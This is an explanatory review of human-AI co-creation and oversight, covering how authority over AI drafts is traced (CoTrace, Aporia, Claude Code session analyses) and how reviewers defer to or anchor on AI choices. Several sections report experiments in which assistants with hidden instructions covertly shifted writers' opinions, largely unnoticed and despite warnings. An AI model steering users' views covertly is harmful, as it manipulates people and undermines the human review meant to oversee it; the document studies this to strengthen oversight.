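# Who decides when people finish AI drafts: evidence from human-AI co-creation and what it means for oversight

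## What it means to decide when a person and an AI write together

In human-AI co-creation, a person and an AI system both contribute to the same product, such as an essay, a program, a data analysis or an image. In one common form, the AI produces a complete draft and the person finishes it by reviewing, editing and approving it. For example, a lawyer might finish a contract that a language model wrote, or an analyst might finish a report whose figures and prose came from an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little prompting. The person then signs the work, and employers and clients tend to take the signature as proof that a human decided.

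*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure, how to interpret ambiguous evidence and what to do next. Whether this assumption holds depends partly on what "deciding" means. A person can have full rights over a document and have decided almost nothing in it. Someone can also decide everything important in the instructions without typing any of the document's words.

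### From mixed initiative to co-writing

Researchers were asking when a program should act and when it should wait for its user long before language models could write. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published a set of principles for mixed-initiative systems, tools in which both the person and the machine can propose, change or continue the work. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) summarises these principles as optimising the interaction by utility and uncertainty. Roughly, the program estimates how likely the user is to want something and weighs the benefit of helping against the harm of helping wrongly. For example, when a mail program detects what may be a meeting invitation, it opens the calendar if its confidence is high, asks the user if it is moderate, and does nothing if it is low. The user already has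 a goal here, and the program only has to infer it.

Creative work is harder to fit into that scheme, because people often start without a clear goal. Georgios Yannakakis, Antonios Liapis and Constantine Alexopoulos applied mixed initiative to such work in 2014. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tool, Lode Encoder, which shows a game designer several complete AI-generated levels and lets the designer "paint" pieces of them onto a new one. Its makers deliberately left out ordinary editing tools, so the designer has to work with the levels the model generates. Another later tool, Cobbie, is a small robot that sketches on paper beside a designer, who chooses when to hand it the pen and which area it may draw in.

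*Incipit* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) traces writing tools from Creative Help, which in 2015 suggested the next sentence of a story, to Wordcraft and TaleBrush in 2022. Wordcraft supported free-form co-writing, and TaleBrush let a writer steer the text by drawing a character's rising and falling fortunes as a curve. In 2023, Dramatron generated scripts from a one-line summary, working through characters, locations and story beats to dialogue. Over those eight years, the machine's contribution grew from a sentence to a script, and the writer did less composing and more specifying beforehand and correcting afterwards.

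### What "full control" covers

Singh and colleagues sorted 62 papers on co-creative systems, published between 2015 and 2023, by how much control the user had over the AI's contributions. In 28 papers, the user had no control and could not change or remove anything the AI had added. In one drawing program, for example, the person and the AI could both add lines, but neither could erase them. In another 16 papers, the user had limited control and steered within boundaries set by the AI, for instance by picking one of five continuations for a story. In the remaining 18, the user had full control and could change or remove anything the AI had contributed, as in a songwriting tool that let people accept, edit or reject each suggested lyric and melody.

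People like having control, which Singh and colleagues associate with more satisfaction, more trust and a stronger sense of ownership. In a study of a tool for assembling mood boards, 8 of 16 participants mentioned liking that the system left decisions to them, and in a writing study people felt more ownership when they made the final edit. But these findings are only about how people felt. The review's definition of full control assumes that people who can alter the AI's input also control the outcome, and that assumption needs more support than the review gives it. Being able to alter something only means having permission to, so a tool would fall in the same class whether its users rewrote every line or left every line alone. The review also excluded academic writing and software development, so its counts describe how researchers built art tools and are weak evidence about offices.

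A writer can have full control over a text but little influence on it, partly because much of what determines the text is not visible in it. In a long story, choices about conflict, theme, pacing and point of view have to fit together across many scenes. Liu and Zhao observe that when a writer goes straight from prompt to prose, those choices are compressed into the prompt or left implicit in the model's parameters. The writer can revise the output but has few ways to inspect the assumptions behind it. A writer with a deadline will mostly change adjectives, because that takes seconds, while changing the point of view means redoing most of the story.

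Liu and Zhao built Incipit to open up that hidden layer, with an editable plan that comes before any prose, and their candid account of the prototype includes a small technical example of the same problem. A writer can rewrite the "creative cores" at the top of the plan. The component that generates scenes, however, goes on reading a copy of the underlying propositions that the system saved earlier, so the writer's changes and the material that feeds the prose can drift apart. Every field is editable, and some of the edits do not reach the place where they would count. (Liu and Zhao have not yet run a controlled user study, so whether the visible plan gives writers more influence in practice is open.)

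Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 134 papers, use "agency" for intentionally starting something and directing it towards a goal, and "control" for the commands and manipulations that carry out an intention. Having full control over a text in this sense does not establish where the intentions came from.

### Five acts of deciding

"Deciding" can usefully be split into five acts. The table illustrates them with an invented case in which a charity officer asks an AI agent to evaluate a job-training scheme and write the report.

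| Act | What it settles | In the charity's report |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | What the work is for and what would count as success | The officer wants to know whether the scheme raised earnings, rather than whether trainees enjoyed it |
| Generating options | Which possibilities anyone considers | The agent suggests two groups of people to compare the trainees with |
| Choosing | Which possibility goes ahead | The officer picks one of the two groups |
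| Editing | How the chosen version reads and works in detail | The officer corrects a figure and tones down the headline |
| Vetoing | Whether the result goes out at all | The officer refuses to sign until someone reruns the analysis |

Different parties can have authority over different actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, treats permission as specific to each action, including proposing, recommending, executing, approving, redirecting and stopping. An agent might be allowed to propose and execute freely, while only a person may approve or stop.

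Most people take a human's "final say" to mean a veto, which is a limited power because it can block a bad option but cannot supply a good one that nobody generated. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader gives three everyday cases: a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each makes a choice and could refuse what the software offers, but the recruiter never considers an applicant whom the software left off the shortlist. Bader's piece is opinion and presents no data, but the cases are easy to recognise.

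The three levels of user control are defined by choosing, editing and vetoing, not by who set the goal. Only 5 of the 62 papers in the same review dealt with clarification, the stage at which people work out what the problem is, while 49 dealt with coming up with ideas. That could mean that people kept control of the goals. But 23 papers described systems that looked for goals or directions the user had not set, so even in this older literature the work did not always divide neatly into people setting the aim and machines carrying it out.

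A person can be in charge without performing all five acts. A magazine editor who commissions an article, rejects the first angle and accepts the second has decided a good deal without writing a sentence. For oversight, it matters which acts the person performed, on which parts of the work, and whether those parts made a difference.

### Shaping, deferring and anchoring

Shaping means setting the goals, requirements or content of the work, rather than carrying them out. If the charity officer tells the agent to measure earnings two years after the course and to count the people who dropped out, she has shaped the report, even if the agent writes every word. If she changes "utilise" to "use" on thirty pages, she has done very little to shape the report, despite making many edits.

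Deferring means adopting the AI's choice because the AI made it, whether or not the person notices. For example, the agent might leave the dropouts out of the analysis. The officer sees this, assumes there was a reason and moves on, but she would also have accepted the analysis if the agent had counted them. Deferring is easy to confuse with agreeing, because an officer who had thought about the dropouts and preferred to exclude them would sign an identical report.

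Anchoring means ending up closer to a first proposal than one would have without seeing it. Suppose the agent drafts a budget of £80,000 for next year. The officer thinks that is too high and cuts it to £70,000, but she would have chosen £50,000 if she had started from a blank page. The draft raised her figure by £20,000 even though she disagreed with it. A colleague's draft could have had the same effect, because anchoring, unlike deferring, depends on what came first and not on who or what made the choice.

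None of this is bad in itself. If £80,000 was the better estimate, moving towards it improved the budget. But deferring and anchoring are both defined by what the person would have done otherwise, and a finished document doesn't record that.

### Formal and real authority

Economists met the same problem in companies, where managers approve proposals that other people prepare. The standard treatment, published by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in 1997, distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. In their model, a principal has the right to pick a project and an agent can recommend one. Finding out what the projects are worth takes effort, and either party may fail to do it. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent does, she does best to accept the recommendation, as long as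 their interests overlap enough. If the principal becomes informed with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, the agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. So if a reviewer works out her own view on one choice in five and the drafter is always informed, the drafter effectively settles 80% of the choices, even though the reviewer has formal authority over all of them.

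In this model, rubber-stamping can be sensible, because checking takes effort and an approver who shares her agent's aims may lose little by skipping it. The risk is that their aims differ. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in management, cites Wouter Dessein's 2002 refinement that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. It then argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off. This conclusion is deduced from theory, and experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

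Nicolai Foss, who writes on the economics of organisations, made the same connection in an essay of 7 November 2026 titled "The Illusion of 'a Human in the Loop'?". A human in the loop is a person whose involvement is supposed to keep an automated process in check. Foss starts from Anthropic's randomised trial, in which professional analysts mostly went along with the options their AI agent favoured. According to Heil (2026), in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, Foss cares less about the exact rate than about how an agent heavily influences a decision without formally making it. He concedes that AI agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. This is a real gap in the analogy, because the 1997 model relies heavily on incentives. The model's point about information still applies, since whoever gathers and analyses the material has a large say in what the approver sees.

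Foss names three conditions for real oversight. One is that the reviewer has enough expertise to know what would make a recommendation questionable. He connects this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 analysis of automation, in which she argues that automation takes routine practice away from people but leaves them responsible for the unusual cases that practice would have prepared them for. He worries that junior analysts who routinely accept an AI's specifications may never learn to judge between competing ones. Passi (2026) makes a stronger claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that extended use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

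The reviewer also needs independent judgement, which means considering alternatives instead of starting from the AI's framing. A reviewer can be diligent and still lack this judgement. Heil describes a workshop where people using Microsoft's Copilot assistant checked that an answer had sources. Nobody had updated those sources in 2026, but the participants did not check for that.

Finally, she needs effective authority, which means time, access to information and freedom from pressures that make approval automatic. Data & Society (2026) similarly advises organisations to assign oversight only along with the time, training, authority and domain expertise that make intervention meaningful. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* adds that the approver must be able to inspect evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate. It also warns that explanations and confidence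 scores have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together, so attaching them to a draft does not make the approval real.

These lists overlap so much that one working definition can cover them. Meaningful oversight is review by someone with the knowledge, independence, time and power to change the outcome, though laws have their own definitions. The lists come from reasoning and experience, and none of them includes a threshold for how much time or expertise is enough. Foss does not want a person involved in every decision. He accepts that AI may handle some decisions better, and that deferring to it can help people avoid mistakes. But he warns organisations not to assume that each approval reflects a separate evaluation. If three departments approve the same investment after consulting the same AI system, the investment may have been evaluated only once.

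### Why a draft is harder to judge than a recommendation

Most older research on how people use machine advice studied simpler situations, such as one in which a program marks a scan as suspicious, a doctor agrees or disagrees, and a biopsy later shows who was right. The doctor knows what the question is and it has a correct answer, so researchers can define overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting right advice. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind Anthropic's trial, point out that these definitions assume a ground truth, an answer that is correct whoever gives it. Many expert choices have no such answer, because the evidence supports more than one defensible option and the choice depends on the assumptions of whoever makes it.

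A draft is full of such choices, all unmarked. One sentence in the charity's report states as fact that "Trainees' earnings rose 6% more than those of comparable applicants." The arithmetic may be flawless, but the figure also depends on five choices by a person or the AI: earnings over hours worked, an average over a median, one follow-up period over another, a rule for who counts as a trainee, and a standard for who is comparable. Another competent analyst could defend different choices and report 2%. An officer who checks the 6% against the spreadsheet will find that it matches, and will have accepted all five choices without noticing them.

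The choices also depend on one another. A different comparison group changes the tables, then the headline, then perhaps the recommendation, so changing an early choice takes more work as the draft gets longer. A single recommendation is easy to reject, but someone who receives twenty finished pages has a reason to keep the early choices even when she doubts them.

Drafts also contain plain errors, such as a wrong total or a citation to a case that does not exist, and the vocabulary of overreliance works well for those. The officer therefore has two jobs. She has to catch the mistakes, and she has to settle the choices that have no correct answer, which she can do only if she notices them. Being good at one job is weak evidence of being good at the other.

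## Listing the decisions in a draft and tracing who made them

To judge whether a sign-off was real oversight, an assessor first has to list the separate decisions in the draft, then work out who proposed each one, who changed it and whether anyone considered it at all. Asking whether a doctor "decided" a whole letter gives no useful answer, because she may have thought hard about one sentence and skimmed the next. It is much easier to establish whether she decided that the patient needs an X-ray.

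### What counts as one decision

Programmers who work with AI agents have the same problem. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) usefully define a decision as a small choice about how software will behave. A person should be able to grasp its implications at a glance, and it should be concrete enough to turn into a test. They imagine a developer who is building a website where researchers review each other's papers. He asks an AI agent to control who can see what, and it returns a long plan that hides reviewers' names from authors. He accepts the plan without noticing that reviewers can still see who wrote each paper, or that this was something to decide.

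The researchers built a tool, Aporia, that asks the developer yes/no questions before it writes any code and keeps the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank. In their study of 14 programmers, participants' understanding of the design matched the finished code more closely when they used Aporia than when they used an ordinary planning agent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a list of decisions can help the person making them as well as whoever checks the work later.

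Decisions in prose can also be written as yes/no questions. "Should this patient wait for her next appointment?" is a decision because competent doctors could answer it differently, whereas "Is 'physiotherapy' spelt correctly?" is only a check. The list also needs questions about what the draft leaves out, which are the hardest to write because nothing in the draft points to them.

### A reply about a sore elbow

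*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes software at UC San Diego Health that reads a patient's message and usually puts a draft reply in the doctor's inbox within a minute. The paper prints some of the drafts next to the replies doctors sent.

One patient's knee had improved but an elbow hurt. The AI's 103-word draft welcomed the news about the knee, suggested a possible X-ray or physical therapy for the elbow, and left that choice for an appointment. It also explained where test results would appear. The doctor kept the sentence about the knee and replaced the rest, sending a 59-word message. The doctor wrote that X-rays would probably show little unless there had been a fall or an impact, and that the patient should make or keep the appointment to be examined first.

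| Decision | AI's draft | Reply sent | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency: can the elbow wait for the appointment? | Yes | Yes | The AI proposed it and the doctor kept it |
| Advice: should an examination come before any X-ray? | Left open | Yes | The doctor |
| Advice: would a recent injury make an X-ray more useful? | Not mentioned | Yes | The doctor |
| Omission: should the reply explain where to find test results? | Yes | No | The doctor |
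| Omission: should it list warning signs, such as fever or a numb hand? | No | No | Unknown |
| Tone: should it open with the good news about the knee? | Yes | Yes | The AI proposed it and the doctor kept it |

The doctor clearly made the decision about the X-ray. The doctor replaced the draft's clinical advice, which Tai-Seale and colleagues consider outside the AI's scope. This would also look like thorough finishing by edit distance, since the doctor kept only one sentence of the draft.

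The urgency and warning-sign rows are harder to trace. The doctor may have considered and rejected an earlier visit, or may never have thought of it. The same goes for the warning signs, which appear in neither version. These decisions take up almost no space in the reply, but they can matter most to the patient. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, asked six cancer doctors to assess AI drafts of replies to simulated patients. In 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors saw a risk of severe harm if the draft went out unedited, and in one, a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it.

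Chen and colleagues also prepared a checklist of ten kinds of content, including instructions to come in urgently, actions the doctor will take, self-care advice and a contingency plan. Two doctors applied it to 50 replies and agreed well, with a kappa of at least 0.75 in every category (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A checklist written beforehand is a good way to catch omissions because the assessor has to check for every item on it, such as a contingency plan, and doesn't have to remember what to look for.

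Some decisions don't change the wording of a draft. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studies novices who edit audio descriptions, the spoken narration that makes videos accessible to blind viewers. The study scores contributions to text, timing, playback and voice separately, because an editor who moves a description into a gap in the dialogue may have improved it without changing a word. Similarly, comparing texts would not reveal a doctor's decision to phone a patient instead of sending the draft.

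### How CoTrace scores a conversation

A person can fill in that table by hand for a short reply. For longer conversations, *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, which uses language models to do something similar automatically.

Suppose the doctor had handled the elbow message in a chat window. (This conversation and its scores are invented.) The doctor asks the AI for a reply. The AI suggests mentioning an X-ray and writes a draft. The doctor says an examination must come before any X-ray, and the AI rewrites the reply.

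CoTrace first splits the conversation into actions, the smallest things a speaker does in a turn, such as asking, suggesting or drafting. It labels an action "shaper" if it proposes goals, ideas or requirements, "executor" if it carries out the work, and "other" if it does neither. It also identifies what the conversation should produce, which Kim and colleagues write as a goal *g* = (*o*, *R*), where *o* is the desired outcome and *R* is the set of requirements it should meet. In this example, *o* is a reply to the patient, and one requirement in *R* is that an examination comes before any X-ray. A reader must be able to check each requirement with a yes or no.

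Next, CoTrace extracts the requirements and records who created, revised or deleted each one. A language model then judges which actions influenced each requirement. An action has direct influence if it states, changes or fulfils the requirement, and indirect influence if it provides context that leads someone to the requirement. For example, the AI never asked for an examination, but it indirectly influenced that requirement by suggesting an X-ray, which the doctor objected to. Direct influence scores 4 or 5, and indirect influence scores 1 to 3. Actions in the turn where a requirement first appears score 5.

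| Action | Role | Influence on "examination before any X-ray" |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor asks for a reply | Shaper | 1 (indirect) |
| AI suggests an X-ray | Shaper | 3 (indirect) |
| Doctor says an examination must come first | Shaper | 5 (direct) |
| AI rewrites the reply | Executor | 5 (direct) |

Finally, CoTrace adds up the scores. The contribution of speaker *p*, in a given role, to requirement *r* is

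*M*(*p*, role, *r*) = Σ *I*(*a* → *r*)

where *I*(*a* → *r*) is the influence of action *a* on the requirement, and the sum covers every action by that speaker in that role. So *M*(doctor, shaper, *r*) = 1 + 5 = 6, *M*(AI, shaper, *r*) = 3 and *M*(AI, executor, *r*) = 5. The doctor did 6/9 of the shaping, or 67%, and the AI did all of the execution.

CoTrace scores the whole reply by adding up the points for each requirement. If the doctor also asks for fewer than 60 words, and nothing else influenced that request, the doctor gains another 5 points and now has 11 of the 14 shaping points, or 79%. The doctor gets almost as many points for the word limit as for the medical instruction. CoTrace scores how strongly each action influenced a requirement but doesn't weight requirements by importance, so an assessor has to judge that separately.

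### Who shaped 638 conversations

Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 real conversations from a public dataset: 293 about writing, 177 about programming, 92 about data analysis and 76 about planning. Across the four tasks, users supplied 75–89% of the shaping and models did 96–99% of the execution. Models rarely influenced the overall aim, but they had more influence on sub-goals and the most on individual requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than users did.

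So people set the direction, but the models tended to add technical constraints, assumptions and correctness checks, some of which users rarely specified themselves. Such choices can determine a result, as with the rule for who counts as a trainee in the charity's report.

The models also influenced requirements that came from the users. Kim and colleagues examined 30 of these closely and found that in 18 the user was reacting to a draft, a plan or other material from the AI. The doctor's instruction about the X-ray fits this pattern. Drafts are helpful in this way, because people often discover what they want by seeing something they don't want. But the draft also determines much of what users consider. A doctor who reads about an X-ray will think about X-rays, but won't be prompted to think about a numb hand that the draft doesn't mention.

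Kim and colleagues then compared chats with logs from autonomous agents, which can use tools without sending a message first. The agents introduced far fewer of the requirements than the chat assistants did.

| Task | AI's share of requirements in chats | AI's share with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

The two sets of logs come from different settings, so the gap could have several causes. To isolate one, Kim and colleagues ran 288 simulations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. The only difference in set-up was that the assistant had to send a message before using any tool in half of the simulations. Those assistants contributed directly to 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% for assistants without that rule.

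Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. It is at least as plausible that CoTrace misses some of that initiative, because it looks for requirements that someone states or adopts as binding, and an agent that works silently states fewer of them. The judging model is also told to exclude advice, implementation methods and one-off decisions. In practice it does credit AI systems with some requirements that they introduced while doing the work, but it will tend to miss choices made in a draft without comment. In the elbow case, it would pick up the order of examination and X-ray, because the doctor insisted on it, but it might never list the decision to wait for the appointment, because neither side discussed it. A low score for a quiet agent is therefore weak evidence that a person made the decisions.

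Vague instructions had an even larger effect. When Kim and colleagues told the simulated users to be unsure about what they wanted, the assistants' share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. This doesn't necessarily make the work worse, since the number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the result across the simulations.

### Planning and execution in Claude Code

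Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more work. It analyses about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript, classed each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

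Professional developers described a similar division in a survey from outside Anthropic. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 23 respondents called agents unsuitable for high-level planning and 13 called them suitable. Twelve called agents unsuitable for replacing human expertise or decision-making, and none called them suitable. These are opinions about what agents should do, though, and a developer could sincerely hold them and still accept a single-blind plan without noticing.

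Claude's 30 per cent share of planning decisions is also substantial. If a session contains ten planning decisions, Claude makes three, and one could be the definition of "done". Important choices can occur in both planning and execution. Deciding how to treat missing values in a dataset looks like execution, but it can reverse the conclusion.

Still, a person who leaves a lot of work to the agent isn't necessarily giving up control, because an expert can decide more with one instruction. Each prompt from users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as experts led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. The experts' sessions also succeeded more than twice as often by the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests. However, the classifier's ratings depended partly on whether users corrected Claude or Claude corrected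 them, so it may have rated some people as experts because their sessions were going well.

Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. The 70% therefore applies to sessions where someone was exchanging prompts with the agent, and the figure may be quite different in non-interactive use.

### What people notice when they see the analysis

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people know how much they contributed. Ten participants planned a trip with a chatbot, then rated their own and the chatbot's contributions from 1 to 5. They rated the contributions again after looking at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation. Their ratings of their own execution fell by 1.8 points on average, and their ratings of the chatbot's execution rose by 0.5.

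The paper's abstract describes this drop, in ratings of who carried out the work, as a shift of "nearly 2 points." Average ratings for shaping the goals barely changed, rising by 0.2 points for the participants and falling by 0.4 for the chatbot. Individual ratings changed more, by an average of 1.0 point for the participants and 1.6 for the chatbot, but the increases and decreases largely cancelled out.

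Nine of the ten said the tool helped them notice something. One agreed with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another objected that CoTrace gave no credit for the thinking involved in choosing between the chatbot's options. The study had no comparison group, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have anchored on the scores they saw.

Asking people afterwards who made each decision is less reliable than keeping a log. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) notes that people misremember whether ideas and text came from them or from the AI, especially when the two worked together. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) investigates this problem. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, going back over the history sometimes reminded participants of choices they had forgotten, but it didn't always change how they judged their contribution.

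People who agree about what happened can also disagree about what it means. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and grade two assignments, taking into account the AI logs of the students who wrote them. One grader gave one of the assignments zero and the other gave it full marks, and neither changed their mind after seeing CoTrace's analysis. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper, argues that a trace cannot determine whether a contribution was legitimate or who is responsible when a judgement shaped by AI causes harm.

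### How far to trust the attribution

Both CoTrace and the Claude Code analysis rely on language models as judges. To validate CoTrace, one author checked 532 extracted items from 37 conversations and accepted between 92% and 97% of them, depending on the step. The check did not measure how many items the judge failed to list. This is a serious gap for oversight, because a reviewer is most likely to have overlooked the decisions nobody mentioned.

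The results also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5.2, the main judge, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet overlapped by 70% on which actions gave rise to which requirements. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the overlap was 28%, and it traced 77% of requirements to the AI, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2. Kim and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's output, and at an error rate of 30% people still did most of the shaping and models most of the execution. So the broad pattern is fairly robust, but a score for one person on one document is not. In the elbow example, the doctor's share of the shaping rises from 67% to 100% if the judge treats the X-ray suggestion as part of drafting and labels it "executor".

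Anthropic could check some of its classifications against automatic records. When its model labelled a session as creating or modifying code, the records showed code changes more than 90% of the time. There is no such record of who made a decision, and Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

Even better judges would make some errors because two different histories can leave the same transcript, as Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) point out in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*. A doctor might work out that an examination should come first and type the instruction, or might paste it from another AI tool. If the doctor's true contribution is 6 points in one history and 0 in the other, any estimate from the transcript must be wrong by at least 3 points in one of them. In general, the worst-case error is at least half the gap between the largest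 and smallest contributions that fit the transcript. Estimates can still be accurate on average where an organisation knows how its staff usually work.

Amin and colleagues also show how easily a plausible measure of human contribution can go wrong. They tested a score based on how much a prompt helps a language model predict the final text. If the text has 100 units of surprise without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 1 − 40/100, or 60% human. They then put eight random codes into prompts and asked the model to copy them into its articles. For one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when scored with the full prompt and 15% when scored with the codes removed from the prompt.

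Even a complete and accurate log, like the finished document, doesn't show what the person would have done without the AI. Chen and colleagues' study is valuable because it has that baseline. The six doctors first answered messages on their own and later edited AI drafts. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. In content, the edited replies differed clearly from the doctors' own replies but not detectably from the drafts. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in, and more likely to offer education and self-care advice.

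Agreement among the edited replies was also higher, with kappa rising from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues see possible benefits, including more consistent and informative replies, but also signs that doctors adopted the AI's assessment instead of using the AI to express their own. The study used only six doctors and simulated patients, so it can't show how common this is in a clinic.

Another approach is to look at many cases at once. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines a person's unique share in the outcome as the fraction of the total uncertainty that remains after accounting for everything the automation did. Suppose half of all replies tell the patient to come in this week and half say to wait, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the doctor's reply matches the draft 90% of the time, whichever option the draft recommends,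 0.47 bits remain, and the doctor's unique share is 47%. If the reply always matches, the share is zero. But a doctor who examines every case and independently reaches the AI's conclusion each time would also score zero. To tell that doctor from one who defers, a researcher has to change what the AI proposes and see whether the doctor's choice changes with it, which is the idea behind the flip rate.

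## Testing how far AI suggestions steer writers and designers

A finished text that matches an AI's suggestions is weak evidence of influence, because the writer may already have agreed with them. To find out whether suggestions change what people write, researchers have to give different suggestions to similar groups of people. If they assign the suggestions at random, the groups start out with roughly the same opinions. If the groups' texts then differ by more than chance would explain, the suggestions probably caused the difference.

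A study that compares people who write with an AI to people who write alone measures every effect of using the assistant, including the interruptions and the saved typing. Comparing people whose assistants lean in opposite directions isolates the effect of that lean, which is how a flip rate works. Fiction and design seldom offer two opposite leans, so researchers in those fields mostly test whether people who use the same AI produce more similar work.

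### An assistant with a hidden opinion

Much of the later work builds on an experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. They could press the tab key to accept each word. In one group, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media was good, and in the other, that it was bad.

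Independent judges then labelled the sentences. People who wrote alone argued that social media was good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Compared with them, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post about 0.29 points in the direction of its lean. That is about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much the posts normally differed, so the average posts written with the two assistants were about one standard deviation apart.

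Participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish. The effect was larger (0.38 points) among people who took less than 160 seconds, but it was still 0.20 points among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences. People chose their own pace, so this comparison isn't randomised, but haste is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and accepted only 11.5% whole.

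In a survey after the task, 45% of the group with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, less than half as much as they shifted the posts. A person can therefore sign a text that leans further towards the AI's view than they do.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. Only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted. Jakesch and colleagues had to form these groups by asking people after the task what they had thought before it, and the assistant had already shifted those answers slightly.

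### Changes of opinion after writing

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the change in opinions more thoroughly in two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Four of the six authors had also worked on the 2023 experiment, so an independent replication would still be valuable.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of the tests. Others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant. On a five-point scale, people who used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments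 probably account for only part of the shift.

To avoid relying on people's memory of their earlier views, the researchers in the second experiment surveyed 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. They then assigned them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions with a conservative or liberal lean, depending on the topic. People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while people who wrote alone did not. This is good evidence that an assistant with a political lean can change opinions, at least for a short time. It is less direct evidence of a flip rate, because the experiment compared having the assistant with having none, not with having one that leaned the opposite way.

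The researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," co-author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. This suggests that organisations can't rely on a disclaimer above the draft. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

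Roughly 30% of participants who had the autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of its text. Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among them, whereas Science News gives the half-point figure for everyone who saw suggestions, including those who accepted nothing. Only Dolan's account implies that reading suggestions is enough to change someone's mind. If it is right, the AI could influence a writer without any AI contribution appearing in a log of accepted text.

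It is also unclear why writing with suggestions shifts opinions more than reading a list does. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's arguments easier to remember. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish these explanations, and they didn't measure whether the shift lasts for weeks or months.

### What happens while people write

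To study the process itself, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, gave 19 people the social media task and an opinionated assistant based on GPT-3. Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a replay of the session with an interviewer, who paused it when a suggestion appeared or the participant accepted one, and asked what the participant had been thinking. People can still invent reasons after the fact, but a replay makes this harder than an ordinary interview does.

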